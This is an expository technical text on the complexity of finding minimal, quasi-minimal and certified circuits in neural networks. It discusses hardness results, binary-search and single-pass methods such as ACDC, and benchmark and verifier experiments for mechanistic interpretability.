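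That theorem also covers algorithms that take f(k) times polynomial time, so even a fixed-parameter algorithm for small k can't achieve a fixed factor. For polynomial-time algorithms, assuming P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a fixed factor. The proof is a reduction from Hitting Set, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a fixed factor unless P = NP. The reduction builds a graph with one vertex per element and one per set, then joins all the elements to one another and each set to its elements. The smallest dominating set in this graph has the same size as the smallest hitting set.

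The same limit applies directly to necessary circuits, because their reduction starts from Hitting Set. As before, the argument only makes sense if the set must contain only hidden neurons.

For ablation, the Subset Sum network from the section on narrow networks gives a much stronger result. It outputs 0 unless the remaining numbers add up to the target or someone disables all the tests, and each test takes a separate removal. With 20 numbers, 20,000 tests make the gap very large:

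- If some of the numbers add up to the target, at most 20 removals change the output.
- If none do, at least 20,000 are needed.

An algorithm that approximates the answer within a factor of 900 could tell these cases apart. The number of tests can be any polynomial in the number of items, so no fixed approximation factor is possible, even for networks at most four neurons wide. The same network gives the same result for robustness, because the answer there is always one less than the size of the smallest ablation set.

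### Algorithms that may fail

An algorithm might also aim for the exact answer and sometimes miss it. Adolfi and colleagues consider three kinds:

- **Rarely wrong:** it always runs in polynomial time and gives a wrong answer on only a small number of inputs of each length.
- **Usually right:** it uses random numbers, always runs in polynomial time, and has a high probability of being right on every input.
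- **Usually fast:** it uses random numbers, is always right, and has a high probability of finishing in polynomial time.

They state that none of these kinds of algorithm exists for any of their hard problems. The proof in Appendix M is a one-sentence sketch that cites Wareham (2022), *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, a paper on designing robot teams. Wareham bases the corresponding result on "some combination" of two conjectures, P ≠ NP and P = BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have usually-right algorithms, and most specialists believe it equals P.

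A usually-right algorithm for an NP-hard problem would put all of NP in BPP. If P = BPP, P would then equal NP. We can turn a usually-fast algorithm into a usually-right one by stopping it when it takes too long and returning an arbitrary answer. So if P = BPP and P ≠ NP, neither kind of algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem.

P ≠ NP is enough to rule out polynomial-time algorithms that err on at most polynomially many inputs of each length. Suppose an algorithm errs on at most 1,000 inputs of a given length. We can add a neuron with no nonzero connections to the network and vary the digits of its bias to get 2,001 equally long versions of the same problem. The algorithm is right on at least 1,001 of them, so the majority answer is always correct.

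These results have little bearing on methods that work on most networks. In the two randomised kinds, the probability comes from the algorithm's own random numbers, and the guarantee must hold for every network, however contrived. A method that failed on one network in a billion would still not count as rarely wrong, because the number of failures would grow exponentially with the length of the network's description.

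### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues make the problem solvable in polynomial time by no longer requiring the circuit to be small. A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output on the given input and contains at least one known neuron, the breaking point, whose removal makes the circuit fail. The other neurons may all be superfluous. They credit Ramaswamy with a similar idea in his work on animal brains. He had warned that belonging to a sufficient circuit does not show that a neuron has a causal role, since the same circuit without that neuron might also be sufficient. Quasi-minimality guarantees that the breaking point has a causal role within the circuit.

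The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the neurons in some order and remove them one at a time, which gives a sequence of ever smaller networks. The first works, and the last fails.
2. Run the network halfway between a known success and a known failure.
3. If it works, it becomes the new success. If it fails, it becomes the new failure.
4. Repeat until the success and the failure are next to each other. Return the network that works, with the neuron that separates the two as the breaking point.

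Success need not be monotone along the sequence, since a network may fail after one removal and work again after the next. The search still terminates, because a sequence that starts with a success and ends with a failure must change from success to failure at some step.

The network with inhibition from the section on single inputs shows what can happen. It had the hidden neurons p, q, r, s and t. Adding two idle neurons, u and v, gives seven hidden neurons and a sequence of eight networks. Here are two possible orders of removal, which differ only in when v goes:

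| Network | Order 1: removed at this step | Works? | Order 2: removed at this step | Works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | yes | nothing | yes |
| 2 | u | yes | u | yes |
| 3 | p | no | v | yes |
| 4 | q | yes | p | no |
| 5 | s | yes | q | yes |
| 6 | v | yes | s | yes |
| 7 | r | no | r | no |
| 8 | t | no | t | no |

In order 1, the search tests network 4 and then network 6, which both work, and then network 7, which fails. It returns network 6, which consists of the input neuron, r, t and the output neuron, with r as the breaking point. This happens to be the smallest sufficient circuit.

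In order 2, network 4 fails, so the search continues in the first half of the sequence. Networks 2 and 3 work, and the search returns network 3, with p as the breaking point. This circuit has seven neurons, including p, q and s, which the smaller circuit does not contain. Networks 5 and 6 also work, but the search never tests them.

Adolfi and colleagues give the running time as roughly n log n for n neurons. The number of forward passes is a more useful measure, because the time each pass takes depends on the number of connections. Each pass halves the distance between the success and the failure, so the search takes about log₂(n) passes, or 20 for a million neurons. Ranking the neurons beforehand takes extra computation.

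The last network does not always fail. With the strict step, an empty network outputs 0, so if the full network also outputs 0, the last network works and the search has no failing network to start from. One remedy is to keep the input and output neurons and remove only hidden ones. If the network still works with no hidden neurons, it is the smallest sufficient circuit and no search is needed. Otherwise, the search can begin.

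Halving the sequence helps only if each test is quick. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studies Ramaswamy's problems in recurrent circuits, where a neuron's state can depend on its own earlier state. Each test must then determine whether an output neuron eventually becomes active, and a circuit of n on-off neurons may pass through up to 2^n states before that happens.

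Global circuits are difficult because checking each network on every possible input is coNP-hard. The paper lists the global quasi-minimal problem as open. Using a finite set of test inputs avoids this difficulty, since 100 inputs only multiply the number of runs by 100.

### What a quasi-minimal circuit is worth

Hadad and colleagues rank quasi-minimality as the weakest of four notions of minimality. The next weakest is local minimality, which means that removing any single component makes the circuit fail. The two strongest notions, subset-minimality and cardinal minimality, correspond to minimal and minimum circuits respectively. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of five components whose outputs are combined by exclusive-or. The five together form a quasi-minimal circuit, although one of them computes the same function on its own.

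The definition of a quasi-minimal circuit is almost trivial if the output neuron can serve as the breaking point. The whole network then qualifies without any search, because it reproduces its own output and removing the output neuron destroys that output. Excluding input and output neurons helps, but many networks have a hidden neuron that every path from input to output passes through. Such a neuron is a valid breaking point for every behaviour of the network, so identifying it doesn't help explain any of them.

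The size of the circuit depends almost entirely on the order of removal. Suppose a behaviour needs ten particular hidden neurons out of a million, and the others have no effect. The search stops when it reaches the first of the ten. In a random order, this happens after about 91,000 removals on average, which leaves a circuit of about 909,000 neurons. If a good ranking puts the ten among the last 100, the circuit has at most 100 neurons. The user can choose any order, such as one based on gradients, but the algorithm gives no guarantee about the circuit's size.

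Repeating the search can improve on this. After each search finds a breaking point, the method keeps that neuron permanently and continues removing the neurons after it. In the example, ten searches of about 20 runs each would leave exactly the ten neurons that matter. This works because a neuron the circuit needs at one stage there remains necessary as the circuit shrinks. With inhibition, a needed neuron can later become unnecessary, as p does in the seven-neuron network.

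A breaking point in the circuit also may not matter in the full network. In the network for the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the neurons a, b and ab form a quasi-minimal circuit together with the input and output neurons, and a is a breaking point. But the full network still works without any one hidden neuron, including a. Removing a breaking point may therefore not be enough to switch a behaviour off.

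### Quasi-minimal patching

The patching version starts with an input y and a set X of other inputs. The task is to find a set of neurons to patch from y, and one neuron among them, such that two conditions hold:

- With the whole set patched, the network gives the output of y on every input in X.
- Without the patch on the chosen neuron, it gives a different output on at least one input in X.

The search now runs in the opposite direction, from no neurons patched, which must fail, to all of them patched, which must work. Patching no neurons fails only if the original output differs from y for at least one input in X, so the user has to check this first. Patching all of them always works, because patching a whole hidden layer is enough. Only hidden neurons count, because the output neuron would again be a trivial answer.

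For a million neurons and 100 inputs, the search takes about 2,000 patched runs and one run on y.

The order of the neurons affects which ones the search returns. For the path of five vertices, a to e, the network from the patching proof has 15 hidden neurons. If the order begins with the vertex neurons a, b, c, d and e, patching the first three fails and patching the first four works. The search finds this in four patched runs and returns a, b, c and d, with d as the breaking point, although b and d would have been enough. If the order begins with b and d, the search returns only those two.

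If the order begins with the five negation neurons, the search returns all five. This patch is minimal because each neuron in it is a breaking point. However, the full set of negation neurons is a minimal patch for any graph, for the same reason, and it carries no information about which vertices dominate the others.

### Neurons that respond to a concept

Some questions about neurons are easy because each neuron can be judged separately. Neuroscientists have long discussed "grandmother neurons", which would respond only to one person or thing, and AI researchers look for concept neurons and object detectors. Adolfi and colleagues call such neurons gnostic neurons. Given input sets X and Y, a threshold t and a number k, the task is to find at least k neurons whose activation is at least t on every input in X and below t on every input in Y.

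The algorithm runs the network once on each input, records all the activations and checks every neuron against the threshold. With 100 sentences about France and 100 about other countries, this takes 200 runs, whatever the size of the network. Each neuron qualifies or fails regardless of the others, so the algorithm doesn't need to try combinations. The problem also requires at least k neurons rather than at most k, so the best answer is all the neurons that qualify.

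The problem stays easy under reasonable variations, such as giving each neuron its own threshold or accepting a neuron that responds correctly to 95% of the sentences. But if X is defined as every input that meets some condition, rather than given as a list of examples, even checking one neuron is coNP-hard. This is because the neuron might compute a DNF formula, and it would then be active on all inputs exactly when the formula is a tautology.

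A selective neuron may have no influence on the output, for example because all its outgoing weights are 0. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if we also require that silencing or activating the neuron changes the behaviour. This holds when each neuron is tested separately, but finding the smallest group of selective neurons whose joint removal changes the output is hard. In the patching network for a graph, let X contain only the input of all 1s and Y only the input of all 0s. The vertex neurons are then all selective at t = 1, and the smallest group of selective neurons whose removal changes the output on the all-1s input has the same size as the graph's smallest dominating set.

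## Heuristics, solvers and trained networks

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. Researchers still use fast methods to find circuits in trained language models. How close these circuits are to the smallest possible size depends on what the methods guarantee and on how much trained networks resemble the ones in the proofs.

### Removing one component at a time

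The best-known early method is ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as follows. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry information between them. It works back from the output towards the input. It patches each edge to block the information and measures how much the model's predictions change, usually by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the change is small, it removes the edge permanently.

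Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered most of a circuit that earlier researchers had found in a language model, and all of the circuit in toy models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* makes the stronger claim that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for tasks such as indirect object identification.

ACDC runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues think it unlikely to solve the minimal circuit problem. They argue that it finds interesting circuits because it is "well-equipped" to solve quasi-minimal problems, which require only a working circuit with one known breaking point. Hadad and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that any method that makes a single pass over the components reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point during the pass. The first time the method keeps a component, that component is a breaking point of the circuit at that moment.

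The circuit it returns may have no breaking point. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, a, b and c, that each output 1, and an output neuron that computes a + b − c with bias 0.

| Hidden neurons present | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 | 1 |
| b and c | 0 | 0 |
| a and c | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 |
| only a, or only b | 1 | 1 |

A pass in the order a, b, c keeps a and b and removes c. With c gone, either a or b alone is enough, so a second pass would remove a and keep b. The claim by Adolfi and colleagues therefore holds for a circuit that ACDC reaches during its search, but not always for the circuit it returns.

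Repeating the pass until nothing changes makes every remaining component a breaking point, but this can take many more tests. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. For that many edges, the costs that Hadad and colleagues derive come to:

| Method | What it guarantees | Tests for 79,000 edges |
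|---|---|---|
| Binary search | the result has a breaking point | 17 |
| One pass | some circuit along the way has one | 79,000 |
| Repeated passes | every edge in the result is one | up to 3.1 billion |

Even the most computationally demanding of the three methods can return a circuit far larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues construct a network that computes x. One unit outputs x, and the others form any number of pairs in which one unit adds x and the other subtracts it. Removing any single unit changes the output, so with 100 pairs all three methods can return all 201 units, although one would be enough.

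### Ranking components

Most later methods score every component and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* cites the hardness result of Adolfi and colleagues as a reason for this. Its "soft circuit" lists, for each edge, the change in performance when that edge alone is ablated. Where the analysis needs a definite circuit, it uses the 200 highest-ranked components.

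*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the edges of four language models, the largest with four billion parameters. It then tries larger and larger circuits and selects the smallest whose faithfulness reaches 85%. Faithfulness is the normalised score from the discussion of patching, so 100% means that the circuit recovers the whole difference between two prompts. The selected circuit is the smallest of those tried, but a different ranking might give a smaller one. Without the last batch of edges, though, the score falls below 85%, so that batch acts as a breaking point and the procedure fits the quasi-minimal description better than ACDC does.

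*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares such methods on common tasks. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The best results came from attribution methods and from mask optimisation, which trains a switch to keep or remove each component. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports further gains from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. The rankings only compare methods with each other, so they do not measure how close the best method's circuits are to the smallest possible size.

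One experiment does catch a method missing a better circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching on variants of the indirect object task in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the edges. The table shows how faithful the circuits were on two of the variants:

| Circuit found on | Tested on two-person prompts | Tested on letter prompts |
|---|---|---|
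| Two-person prompts | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Letter prompts | 0.42 | 0.40 |

On the two-person prompts, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.07, while one of the same size found on other prompts scored 0.42. The circuit found on three-person prompts scored −0.85 even on those same prompts, so it pushed the model away from the right answer. Circuits could also transfer in only one direction. The circuit found on a variant labelled "filler" scored 0.33 on two-person prompts, but the two-person circuit scored −0.41 on that variant.

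Faithfulness scores can also favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods on each of 14 tasks, using 30 random seeds and 100 prompts per seed, and measured how the resulting 1,680 circuits behaved on separate prompts. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, faithfulness sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one. A faster or even exact search for the most faithful circuit would not help in such cases, because the method has already found the better circuit and a researcher selecting by faithfulness would reject it.

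A common way to check that a circuit is necessary is to remove it and test what is left of the network. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind the answers to single prompts, applied this check to several discovery methods. The remainders scored uniformly low across methods even though the circuits differed in quality, so the check could not distinguish good circuits from poor ones. In terms of the formal problems, it shows that removing the circuit changes the output, which is the ablation property, but does not establish necessity.

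### Many explanations for one behaviour

Benchmarks that compare a method's circuit with a reference circuit work best if there is only one correct answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this holds in networks small enough for them to enumerate every candidate circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

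They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. The network has only 64 subsets of hidden neurons, but a circuit could also leave out any of the network's 18 connections. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, accepting any gate consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

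Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the neurons. They took two ways of building exclusive-or from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates, including when they intervened on the activations. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. Several incompatible explanations therefore met even the stricter requirement of predicting the effects of interventions.

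The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

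Enumerating the circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, which have three neurons each and lead to a single output, yielded 3,209. The whole network has at least as many, because each of these circuits, combined with all the earlier layers, is a circuit for the whole network.

Having many circuits to choose from doesn't necessarily make the smallest one easier to find. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a circuit in favour of another.

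The evidence from language models is less complete, because nobody can enumerate their circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low than when it was high. It also cites earlier work that found structurally different circuits for the same task, including a very sparse one that, like the pair a and b above, has no breaking point, meaning that no single edge is indispensable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes measuring such differences by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews research reporting that several parallel pathways in Llama 2 7B write the answer at the same time. A researcher who finds one of these pathways has a correct account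 of it, but switching it off may leave the behaviour intact.

### SAT solvers and verifiers

The local sufficient circuit problem is in NP, so a SAT solver might find the exact answers that heuristics miss. Adolfi and colleagues raise this possibility but do not report testing it.

The solver's formula needs one variable per neuron to record whether the circuit keeps it, more variables for the bits of each activation, and clauses that encode the arithmetic. In a network with 300 neurons, 22,500 connections, 8-bit weights and 32-bit activations, multiplying by a weight takes up to eight 32-bit additions. A standard adder needs 14 clauses per bit, so the formula needs up to about 80 million clauses for these multiplications. The formula's size grows in proportion to the number of connections, but the solver may still need exponential time.

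Hadad and colleagues use solvers for a harder problem, checking whether a circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most 0.01 in every pixel. They use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a range of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs and tries to prove that no input in the range produces a forbidden output.

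A verifier normally examines one network, so the network and a copy of the circuit are joined into a single larger one. Both halves receive the same image. In the circuit's half, every component outside the circuit is fixed at a constant, usually zero. The two halves' scores for the correct class must not differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

For patching, the circuit's half runs on the original image, while the full network runs on any image in the region. Components missing from the circuit take their activations from the full network, so the proof covers every patch that a nearby image could supply, instead of a few sampled ones. With a third copy, the verifier can check both guarantees at once.

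Hadad and colleagues used these checks in a single pass of removals and compared the result with an otherwise identical pass that tested each removal only on a few sample images. The networks were small, and except in the MNIST digit classifier the components were convolutional filters, each of which looks for one local pattern in an image. The results for a region of inputs, with missing components set to zero, were:

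| Task | Components | Circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Seconds per circuit, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 |

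(The paper also gives 31 as the number of components for MNIST, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits hold throughout their regions, by construction. They are only slightly larger than the others, so most sampled circuits failed because they lacked a few components. Finding certified circuits is slow, because each verifier query on MNIST takes about 18 seconds. The network has 24 hidden neurons, so an exhaustive search for the smallest circuit on a single image would take 17 seconds at a million runs per second, but almost ten years if a verifier query replaced each run.

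The results depend heavily on the size of the region. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 per pixel on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified ones grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The overlap between the two methods' circuits, using the measure described above but with neurons instead of edges, fell from about 0.9 at 0.005 towards 0.5 as the region grew.

With patching, circuits found by setting missing components to zero held in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found using average activations held in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the checks on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, certified circuits were smaller than those found by zero patching, with an average of 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0. On CIFAR-10, certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, which simplifies the network very little.

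### The monotonicity condition

A single pass finds a minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The pass keeps component i only if the circuit at that point fails without it. Any smaller circuit left after later removals must then also fail without i, so i is necessary in the final circuit.

Hadad and colleagues' proof that their combined test is monotonic relies on the earlier assumption about mixed activations, which they call "closed under concatenation". It requires that if one image in the region produces certain activations in some components, and another image produces certain activations in other components, then a single image in the region produces both sets of activations.

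In a plain layered network, this condition holds only if every layer after the first, including the output, is constant throughout the region. For any two images z and z′ in the region, the condition requires some image to produce both the first-layer activations of z and the second-layer activations of z′. Since the first layer determines the second, the second layer must be the same on z as on z′, and so must every later layer. Trained networks practically never satisfy this condition exactly.

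The guarantee of minimality and the lower bounds from blocking sets depend on monotonicity, but the certificates of agreement don't. A stricter test would restore the guarantee and the bounds. It would compute a range for each component from the ranges of the components that feed it, layer by layer, and let every component outside the circuit take any value in its range, independently of the others. When a component is added to the circuit, the value it computes lies within its range, so the test of the smaller circuit has already covered that value. The circuits that pass this test would probably be larger.

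The experiments are consistent with monotonic behaviour. Hadad and colleagues computed lower bounds for 50 MNIST images from blocking sets of up to three neurons, with up to 6,579 sets per image. No circuit was smaller than its bound, and in some runs the single pass found a circuit that matched the bound. Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit was the fastest method but gave larger circuits.

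### Whether trained networks are easier

The hardness proofs use networks built to encode graphs and formulas. Circuits could still be easy to find in trained networks, just as many large instances of Vertex Cover are easy to solve in practice.

Adolfi and colleagues concede that general heuristics might work well if trained networks have a helpful internal structure, such as redundancy. But they hold that the evidence so far "speaks against this", because heuristics give conflicting results and often find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large. They also suggest that experiments show that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity.

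That last suggestion doesn't follow, because a lower bound for trained networks would need a proof about trained networks. Failures of heuristics are also weak evidence of hardness, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, the search on two-person prompts missed a much better circuit that the same fast method found on letter prompts. Computational hardness can't explain that failure, because the better circuit took little compute to find.

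However, the hardness of these networks does not depend on exact weights. In the network built from Clique, the variant with output bias −(m − ½) leaves a margin of one half between success and failure. One can therefore change every weight slightly, including the zero weights between unconnected neurons, without changing which small circuits work, so a little random noise in the weights is not enough to make the problem easy. This does not show whether training ever leads to such networks.

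Trained models do have strong interactions between components, which are one source of the difficulty. In the Gemma-3-12B experiment described earlier, patching ten selected heads recovered far more of the behaviour than patching the whole group that contained them. Methods that judge components one at a time can go wrong in such cases. The best evidence for optimism is that a single pass sometimes matched the lower bound on MNIST, although that bound depends on monotonicity and the network has only 34 neurons. A direct test would compute exact smallest circuits in trained networks of increasing size and compare them with what the heuristics return. The exact search takes seconds for one image on a network like the MNIST one.

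### Heads, blocks and neurons

Researchers can also avoid much of the search by choosing larger units. Together with its 12 MLP blocks, the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small make 156 units, far fewer than its 36,864 MLP neurons. At 100 runs of the model per second, trying every set of three takes:

| Units | Sets of three | Time for one prompt | Sets of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 620,620 | 1 hour 43 minutes | 1.8 × 10^15 |
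| MLP neurons | 8.3 × 10^12 | 2,600 years | 1.3 × 10^39 |

A researcher can therefore find out for certain whether three heads or blocks are enough to change an answer, but for ten units even the coarse search is infeasible without a shortcut.

Searching over coarse components first can also lead a later search for neurons to the wrong place. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 neurons. If five neurons in five different blocks control a behaviour, and one other block controls it only through thousands of neurons acting together, the search over blocks returns that one block. Searching for neurons only inside that block would then miss the group of five. A similar limit applies to the certified circuits on CIFAR-10. Their 72 candidate components are all filters, so the search can't remove any of the 100 neurons in the dense layer near the network's output.

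The theory also carries over most directly to transformers when the search is over neurons. For the sufficient circuit problem, a direct construction proves hardness. It is needed because attention heads and the paths around the MLPs might make circuits easier to find than in an MLP alone. The construction switches off all attention by setting its output weights to zero. The first MLP block contains the vertex neurons from the Clique reduction, and the second contains the edge neurons. Each vertex neuron writes to its own coordinate of the residual stream. The final layer adds up the edge neurons and compares the sum with m − ½. A small set of neurons then reproduces the model's answer if and only if the graph has a clique of k vertices, so the problem is NP-hard even in transformers with only two blocks.

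Real transformers also rescale their activations between blocks, and many use a smooth function in place of ReLU, but neither feature makes the search tractable. A large constant coordinate keeps the rescaling almost the same whichever neurons are missing, and scaling up the inputs makes the smooth function as close to ReLU as necessary. The remaining errors are small enough to fit within the margin of one half.

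The construction has no attention heads, so it doesn't apply to searches over them. The tractability results apply more widely. Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit, for example, only needs to run the model with some units removed, so it works for heads, blocks or neurons in any architecture. Certified circuits are further from use in language models because they depend on verifiers, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges for verifiers.
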